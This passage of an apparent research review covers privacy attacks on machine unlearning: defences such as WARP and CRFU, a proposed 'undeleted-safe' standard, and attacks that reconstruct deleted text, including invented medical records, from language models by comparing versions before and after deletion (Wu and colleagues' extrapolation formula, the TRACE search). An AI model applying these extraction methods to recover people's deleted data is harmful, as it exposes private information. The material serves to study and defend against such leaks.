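Hu and colleagues conclude that all three defences work only by greatly reducing the model's accuracy. Their figures contradict this for fine-tuning, which at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.005 blurred the reconstructions while making the model more accurate. Only the highest rate seriously reduced accuracy. Fine-tuning may therefore work as a defence without much loss of accuracy, though they did not test it against an attacker who knows about it and adapts.

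Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) designed WARP, a defence specifically for approximate unlearning. They attribute the leak to the large gradients of some deleted records and to the unlearned weights staying close to the original ones. WARP changes the weights during unlearning in ways that barely affect the model's predictions. For example, in many networks a developer can double all the weights leading into a neuron and halve all those leading out of it without changing the output. If the developer rescales neurons throughout the network by random factors, an attacker who subtracts the original weights from the unlearned ones gets the effect of the deletion mixed with the effect of the rescaling. Another version of WARP looks for changes that shrink the deleted records' gradients and move the weights away from the original ones, but only in directions that hardly alter the model's outputs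 on retained data.

Maheri and colleagues tested the rescaling version on ImageNet photographs, against an attack that filters out the part of the weight change due to retained data and then searches for the image. The defence raised LPIPS from 0.56 to 0.68 and lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for closer matches, from 10.7 to 7.4 decibels. The undefended reconstructions were already rough, so this test is weak evidence of how WARP would perform against a very accurate attack. They also tested an attacker who knows about the rescaling and searches for the factors along with the image. This helped the attacker when the factors varied little, but not at the largest variation, which was the setting used in the main test.

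How well WARP protected against membership inference depended on the unlearning method. The AUC of an attack with access to the weights fell from 0.659 to 0.533 for one of six methods, but only from 0.938 to 0.907 for the leakiest. WARP lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Adding random noise instead was much less effective. With model accuracy at about 80% in both cases, an attack that used only the model's outputs had an AUC of 0.650 with noise and 0.516 with WARP.

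Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CRFU*, start earlier, with the way the developer trains the original model. One part of the model compresses each input into a short code Z, and another predicts the label from the code. Training minimises

β I(Z; X) − I(Z; Y),

where I(Z; X) is the information the code carries about the input and I(Z; Y) is the information it carries about the label. A larger β makes the code discard more detail. To delete a record, the developer trains the model further so that the record's code becomes generic and no longer predicts its label, with a penalty for straying from what the model had already learned.

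Wang and colleagues deleted nine images and attacked the codes themselves, which contain at least as much information as the model's outputs. The table compares no compression (β = 0) with the strongest compression they tested (β = 1).

| Data | Reconstruction error | Membership inference AUC | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 231 → 668 | 0.674 → 0.515 | 97.45% → 95.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,174 → 1,550 | 0.821 → 0.571 | 84.75% → 82.95% |

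CRFU reduces accuracy by less than two percentage points, but it increases reconstruction error much less for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. A developer cannot add CRFU to an existing model, because the original training must already use compression. The analysis covers attackers who see outputs, not weights, and the deleted labels can still leak. Wang and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. Qian and colleagues tested a defence that also compresses representations, and judged that existing defences have limited effect. Unlike differential privacy used in training the original model, neither WARP nor CRFU limits what every possible attacker can learn.

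### Deleting records to expose the ones that remain

A person can also use deletion requests to learn other people's data. Suppose five people submit the numbers 1, 4, 6, 9 and 12, and a service publishes the median, 6. The attacker, who submitted 12, then asks the service to delete it. Four numbers remain, and the service publishes the lower of the middle two, 4. The attacker could not have learned this number from the first median, and it belongs to someone who never requested a deletion.

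An exact median reveals someone's number even without deletions, so one could blame the median itself. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, therefore constructed a task that a service can perform once with differential privacy, but that exposes nearly the whole dataset if the service repeats it from scratch after each deletion. It works as follows:

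1. The dataset contains ordinary records and some dummy records, called stars, which the attacker controls.
2. The task comes with a fixed list of n counting questions about the ordinary records, such as how many fall in a certain group, divided into batches of t questions.
3. The number of stars determines which batch the service must answer. Each block of 3k stars corresponds to one batch, and the service needs to know the number of stars only to within k, so it can add noise to that count as well as to the answers.
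4. The attacker deletes the stars one by one. Each time another 3k are gone, the service moves on to the next batch.

Each release contains noisy answers to only one batch of questions, too few to reconstruct the data. Once no stars remain, the attacker has answers to all n questions. An earlier mathematical result shows that the attacker can then work out almost every ordinary record, unless the errors in the answers are at least on the order of √n.

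The attacker needs 3kn/t stars. With 1,000 questions in batches of 100 and k = 1, for example, 30 stars would be enough to get every question answered. As the dataset grows, the number of stars has to grow too, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. Such slow growth relies on a weaker form of differential privacy than usual for the single release, with a larger δ, and a stricter form would require more stars. The proof shows that unlearning can leak data in this way even when it meets the standard of perfect retraining. However, the task is artificial, and the proof does not show that an ordinary classifier leaks in this way.

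Cohen and colleagues propose a different standard, which they call "undeleted-safe". Let A(D) be the first output and y₁ … yₖ the deleted records. A system meets the standard if some program, the simulator, can imitate everything the system publishes from those values alone:

Sim(A(D), y₁, …, yₖ) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, yₖ)).

An attacker who could have produced the later outputs without the system's help learns nothing new from them about the remaining records. Stronger versions of the definition cover attackers who choose each deletion after seeing the previous output.

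An exact sum meets the standard, because anyone who knows the old total and the deleted number can calculate the new total. The office in the salary example would therefore also meet it if its staff numbers were public, even though it exposed the departing employee's salary. Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think people should be free to delete their own data despite the risk. The standard also doesn't restrict what the first output reveals. It permits public bulletin boards where users can remove their posts, and some forms of statistical learning.

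An approximate median can pass even though an exact one fails. The service counts the records in each range once, with differential privacy, and publishes medians based on those noisy counts. When someone leaves, it subtracts their record from the noisy counts instead of recounting the remaining data. The original noise still protects the people who stay, and the error it adds does not grow with the number of deletions.

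## Reconstructing deleted text from language models

Comparing two versions of a language model can reveal that a developer deleted a text, and can sometimes reveal the text itself. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, showed that an attacker who already has a text can often tell that a model has unlearned it by comparing only the text's loss under each version. Qian and colleagues found that Chen and colleagues' attack on classifiers also works on a small language model, GPT-Neo-1.3B.

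Unknown text is harder to reconstruct than an image. Hu and colleagues could reconstruct an image by adjusting its pixels a little at a time, but one word can't be gradually changed into another. Attackers can instead build the text one token at a time, using the models from before and after the update to choose each token, as Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did.

### When the attacker knows how the text begins

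*Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on exact unlearning. The attacker knows the start of a deleted text, such as the name and date of birth at the top of a medical record, and can see the probability each version of the model gives to every possible next token.

They assume that training the unlearned model further on the deleted texts would turn it back into the original model. The original model's predictions then lie between those of the unlearned model and those of an imaginary model, q, that perfectly predicts the deleted texts. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every token,

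log p_before = (1 − λ) log p_after + λ log q,

where p_before and p_after are the next token's probabilities in the original and the unlearned model. The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and is larger if the deleted texts had more influence on the original model. Solving for q gives

log q = log p_after + w (log p_before − log p_after), with w = 1/λ.

At w = 1 this is just the original model's prediction, and a larger w exaggerates the difference between the versions.

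Suppose the known part of a record ends with "The patient is allergic to". The original and unlearned models both give "penicillin" a probability of 0.40, while "latex" has 0.30 in the original model and 0.10 in the unlearned one. An attacker using only the original model would pick "penicillin". At w = 2, the formula squares the original model's probability and divides by the unlearned model's, so "latex" scores 0.30² / 0.10 = 0.9 and "penicillin" scores 0.40² / 0.40 = 0.4. The attacker now picks "latex", because its probability fell when the record was removed.

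Dividing by very small numbers can give absurd tokens high scores. A token whose probability fell from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹³ would score 10, higher than both words. The attacker therefore considers only tokens that are plausible under the original model, which in these experiments meant at least 1/100,000 as probable as the most probable token.

### Results after exact unlearning

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B, on three datasets: BBC news from a benchmark called MUSE, TOFU's questions and answers about invented authors, and biology papers from WMDP. They removed 10% of the data and fine-tuned the same pre-trained models again on the rest. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted sentence or, for TOFU, the question.

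The exact extraction rate is the share of deleted texts whose hidden remainder the attack recovers with a ROUGE-L recall of 1.0. ROUGE-L recall is the proportion of the true text's words that appear in the output in the same order. An output can score 1.0 even if it contains extra words, so this criterion is slightly looser than a verbatim match.

| Data and model | Unlearned model only | Original model only | Both versions |
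|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP, Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The unlearned models almost never produced the deleted text on their own, so the deletion had worked by the usual standard. For Phi-1.5 on MUSE and WMDP, using the original and unlearned models together extracted more than twice as much of the deleted text as using the original alone. On MUSE, Llama2-7B had memorised so much that 38.4% of the texts could be extracted from the original model alone, so the comparison added less. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Phi-1.5 for longer. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though, because on WMDP less could be extracted from the original Llama2-7B than from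 the original Phi-1.5, and the comparison still added less.

The attacker also has to choose w. The researchers used 2.0 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama2-7B, which worked well on MUSE when they checked the output against the true texts. A real attacker could not check, and would have to guess w or tune it on an imitation of the target. On a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, the attack raised the rate on TOFU from 1.8% to 5.5%.

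To simulate a more harmful leak, Wu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 1,000 invented medical records, fine-tuned a model on them and then deleted 100 through unlearning. They assumed an attacker might know a patient's name, date of birth or date of visit. The attack recovered the rest of 14 records using only the original model, 21 using both versions and none using only the unlearned model. The researchers had fine-tuned the original model for 11 passes through the data, compared with two or three in the main tests, so that it would learn the long records.

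Two defences reduced extraction in tests on Phi-1.5 and MUSE. Adding unrelated text when retraining, up to ten times as much as had been deleted, helped only slightly. Adding random noise to each training step worked better. With enough noise, comparing the original and unlearned models gave the attacker little more than the original model alone, but the unlearned model was then barely better on the retained data than a model with no fine-tuning.

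The experiment added noise only when retraining the model, not when training the original, so it did not fully test differential privacy. At best, noise in the retrained model limits an attacker to what they could already extract before the deletion.

### When the attacker knows none of the text

*TRACE* (2026) introduced an attack of the same name that needs no part of the deleted text. It targets approximate unlearning, and its main form requires the model's weights from both before and after unlearning.

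A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary and looks it up whenever the token appears in the input. If the developer unlearns a text that contains "monkeypox" but not "violin", the update changes the embedding of "monkeypox" and usually leaves the embedding of "violin" unchanged. The attacker can therefore start by comparing the embeddings before and after unlearning. This narrows a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens to a short list that the deleted texts probably used, but doesn't reveal the order of those tokens.

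This clue is weaker when other embeddings change too. Some models, including Qwen2.5-3B, use the same embeddings to read tokens and to predict them. Each prediction involves every token in the vocabulary, so unlearning alters all the embeddings. For Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers kept the 6,000 tokens whose embeddings had changed most, but many of these tokens were irrelevant. Noise added during unlearning also alters every embedding, and later fine-tuning alters those of the tokens in the new training text.

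To put the tokens in order, the attacker uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. For example, a two-token text has this perplexity if the model assigns its tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8.

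Unlearning raises the perplexity of the deleted text, so the attacker looks for text with a large gap between the versions. Gibberish can also have a large gap, because its perplexity is so high to begin with. The score therefore divides the gap by a power of the original model's perplexity:

score = (PPL_after − PPL_before) / PPL_before^A.

The table shows some invented values, with A = 2.

| Candidate | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Gap | Score |
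|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted sentence | 2 | 20 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary sentence | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Gibberish | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 0.0005 |

The exponent A grows with the length of the text. The first few words of a deleted sentence can have high perplexity even if the model has memorised the sentence, since many sentences might begin that way. A small exponent keeps such fragments in the search, and a larger exponent later removes those that are still not fluent.

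A search that kept only a few top-scoring fragments would soon fill up with near-copies of one deleted text. TRACE therefore separates finding distinct beginnings from completing them:

1. Start with tokens from the short list that could open a sentence, such as those with a capital letter.
2. Extend every fragment with every token on the list, score the results and keep a large number of the best. Repeat until the fragments fall into roughly as many distinct groups as there are texts the attacker hopes to recover.
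3. Complete the fragments with a narrower search. When a text is finished, set aside the fragments that it covers and search again from the others.

At each step, the attacker ranks the fragments twice, once with a smaller exponent and once with a larger one, and keeps the best from each ranking. This retains some fluent beginnings whose perplexity has barely changed.

### How much text TRACE recovers

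The researchers fine-tuned models for five passes, then unlearned small batches of texts. They compared TRACE with the same search guided only by the original model's perplexity. The table gives exact extraction rates on TOFU after gradient ascent in batches of eight. Here the attacker knows none of the text beforehand and has to recover it in full.

| Model | TRACE | Original model's perplexity only |
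|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 78.75% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.5% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 95% | 28.75% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 93.75% | 33.75% |

For LLaMA2-7B, the rate fell to 88.75% in batches of 32 and 71% in batches of 128. Keeping more fragments at each step can offset some of this drop. Another unlearning method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), suppresses the deleted text while keeping the model closer to the original. After NPO on MUSE in batches of 32, keeping three times as many fragments raised the rate from 87% to 93%.

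These rates measure how many deleted texts the attack found but don't account for false texts in its output. In a published example with a batch of 32, TRACE recovered most of the sentences word for word, but it also produced a detailed quotation about a political party's finances that matched none of them. An attacker would have no sure way to tell the recovered sentences from the false ones.

The attack can also run on output probabilities alone, but it must then consider the whole vocabulary at every step. For TinyLlama on MUSE after NPO, using only probabilities lowered the rate from 76% to 55%. With one fewer pass of fine-tuning, the rates were 51% and 27.5%, so the result depends heavily on how well the original model had memorised the text.

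### Defences against TRACE

The researchers tested several changes to the unlearning updates or the finished model. The table gives the average ROUGE-L recall on MUSE and the deleted text's perplexity under the unlearned model. Lower perplexity means the model has forgotten less.

| Model and change | ROUGE-L recall | Perplexity of deleted text |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, none | 0.875 | 20.2 |
| TinyLlama, noise in the updates (highest level) | 0.406 | 16.3 |
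| TinyLlama, smallest 90% of gradient values removed | 0.864 | 12.8 |
| TinyLlama, smallest 99% of gradient values removed | 0.818 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, none | 0.958 | 16.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 30% of weights removed | 0.849 | 13.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 50% of weights removed | 0.639 | 5.1 |

Noise protected the deleted texts best, because it changed so many embeddings that only about 6% of the tokens on the attacker's list came from those texts. The TRACE paper says noise weakens unlearning, but perplexity fell by only a fifth while recall fell by more than half. That looks like a reasonable trade-off, although these figures don't show how noise affected the model's other abilities. Pruning was much worse, because removing 99% of the gradient values nearly cancelled the unlearning and still left most of the text recoverable.

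Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, hardly affected the attack. With the unlearned LLaMA2-7B reduced to 4-bit weights, the exact extraction rate stayed at 95%. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on up to 500 retained texts made reconstruction harder, but TRACE still did better than the search that used only the original model's perplexity.

Exact retraining reduced recovery far more. In the setting where TRACE recovered 51% of the deleted texts after NPO, it recovered 5% after retraining without those texts. Noise from retraining probably hides the deletion here, as it did with images.

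### Why the two studies differ on approximate unlearning

Wu and colleagues also tried their attack after approximate unlearning, where access to the unlearned model helped little. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, the attack scored 7.0% using the original model alone. Adding the unlearned model raised this to 7.3% after gradient ascent and to at most 9.0% across six methods, compared with 12.0% after exact unlearning. TRACE, by contrast, found that approximate unlearning leaked much more than exact unlearning, though the experiments differed in several ways.

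| | Wu and colleagues | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker has | Output probabilities and the start of each text | Both sets of weights |
| Texts deleted together | About 400 | 8 to 128 |
| Passes of fine-tuning | 3 | 5 |
| Unlearned model chosen | Once it reproduces deleted text no better than a retrained model | Closest to a retrained model on both deleted and retained text |
| Search | Keeps one draft | Keeps many drafts |

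Damage to the unlearned model probably explains much of Wu and colleagues' result. Their model scored 0.240 on retained data after gradient ascent, compared with 0.567 after retraining. If a model gets worse at predicting everything, a fall in a token's probability is weak evidence that the token came from a deleted text. The method that did the least damage, with a score of 0.516, also gave the attacker the largest gain. TRACE avoided this problem by choosing unlearned models that still handled retained text about as well as a retrained one.

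Batch size may matter too, since TRACE did worse with 128 texts than with eight. Access to weights helps but is not essential, given the 55% rate from probabilities alone. The search methods also differ. Wu and colleagues' attacker commits to one token at a time, so one wrong choice can spoil the rest of the text, whereas TRACE can drop a draft that goes wrong. When the TRACE researchers gave both attacks the same opening words and the same models, with 16 texts deleted by gradient ascent, TRACE recovered more. Batch size and damage were equal in that test, so the search and the embedding clue must account for the difference.

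The gains are also measured against different baselines. Wu and colleagues' baseline is given the beginning of each text, while TRACE's starts with none of the text and is therefore easier to improve on. No experiment varies these factors separately, so their relative importance is unclear. The low figures from Wu and colleagues are still poor evidence that approximate unlearning is safe, because they come from a weaker search on badly damaged models.

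### How far the results apply to deployed models

The experiments most resemble the case of a company that fine-tunes an open model on a few thousand of its own documents, then deletes some and publishes or shares the new version. Such a company might well make several passes through the data, as the researchers did, and would restart from the same pre-trained model. The results apply much less to text that a large model saw once or twice among trillions of tokens, because both attacks need the original model to have partly memorised the text. However, larger models generally leaked more in TRACE's tests, which its researchers attribute to their greater capacity to memorise.

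Attacking a model through an online service is harder than the tests suggest. Many interfaces return only text or the probabilities of a few top tokens, but the version of TRACE that works without the model's weights needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Attackers who rely on saved answers from the original model face another obstacle. Once the comparison picks a token the original model would not have picked, they need that model's predictions for a sequence they may never have queried. Wu and colleagues had both models available throughout, so the reported rates are probably too high for an attacker who has only saved answers.

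Company insiders who have both snapshots face none of these obstacles, and neither do some participants in federated learning, who receive each new version of the shared model. The TRACE paper points out that if one participant's deletion is the only change between two versions, any other participant could try to reconstruct the deleted text.

Open weights give outsiders access to both the original and unlearned models, since the developer cannot recall the original. Much of the exposure then comes from the first release. In Wu and colleagues' test of Llama2-7B on MUSE, an attacker could extract almost as many texts from the original model alone as from both versions together. Publishing the unlearned version did not prevent that extraction, and it helped the attacker find more texts.
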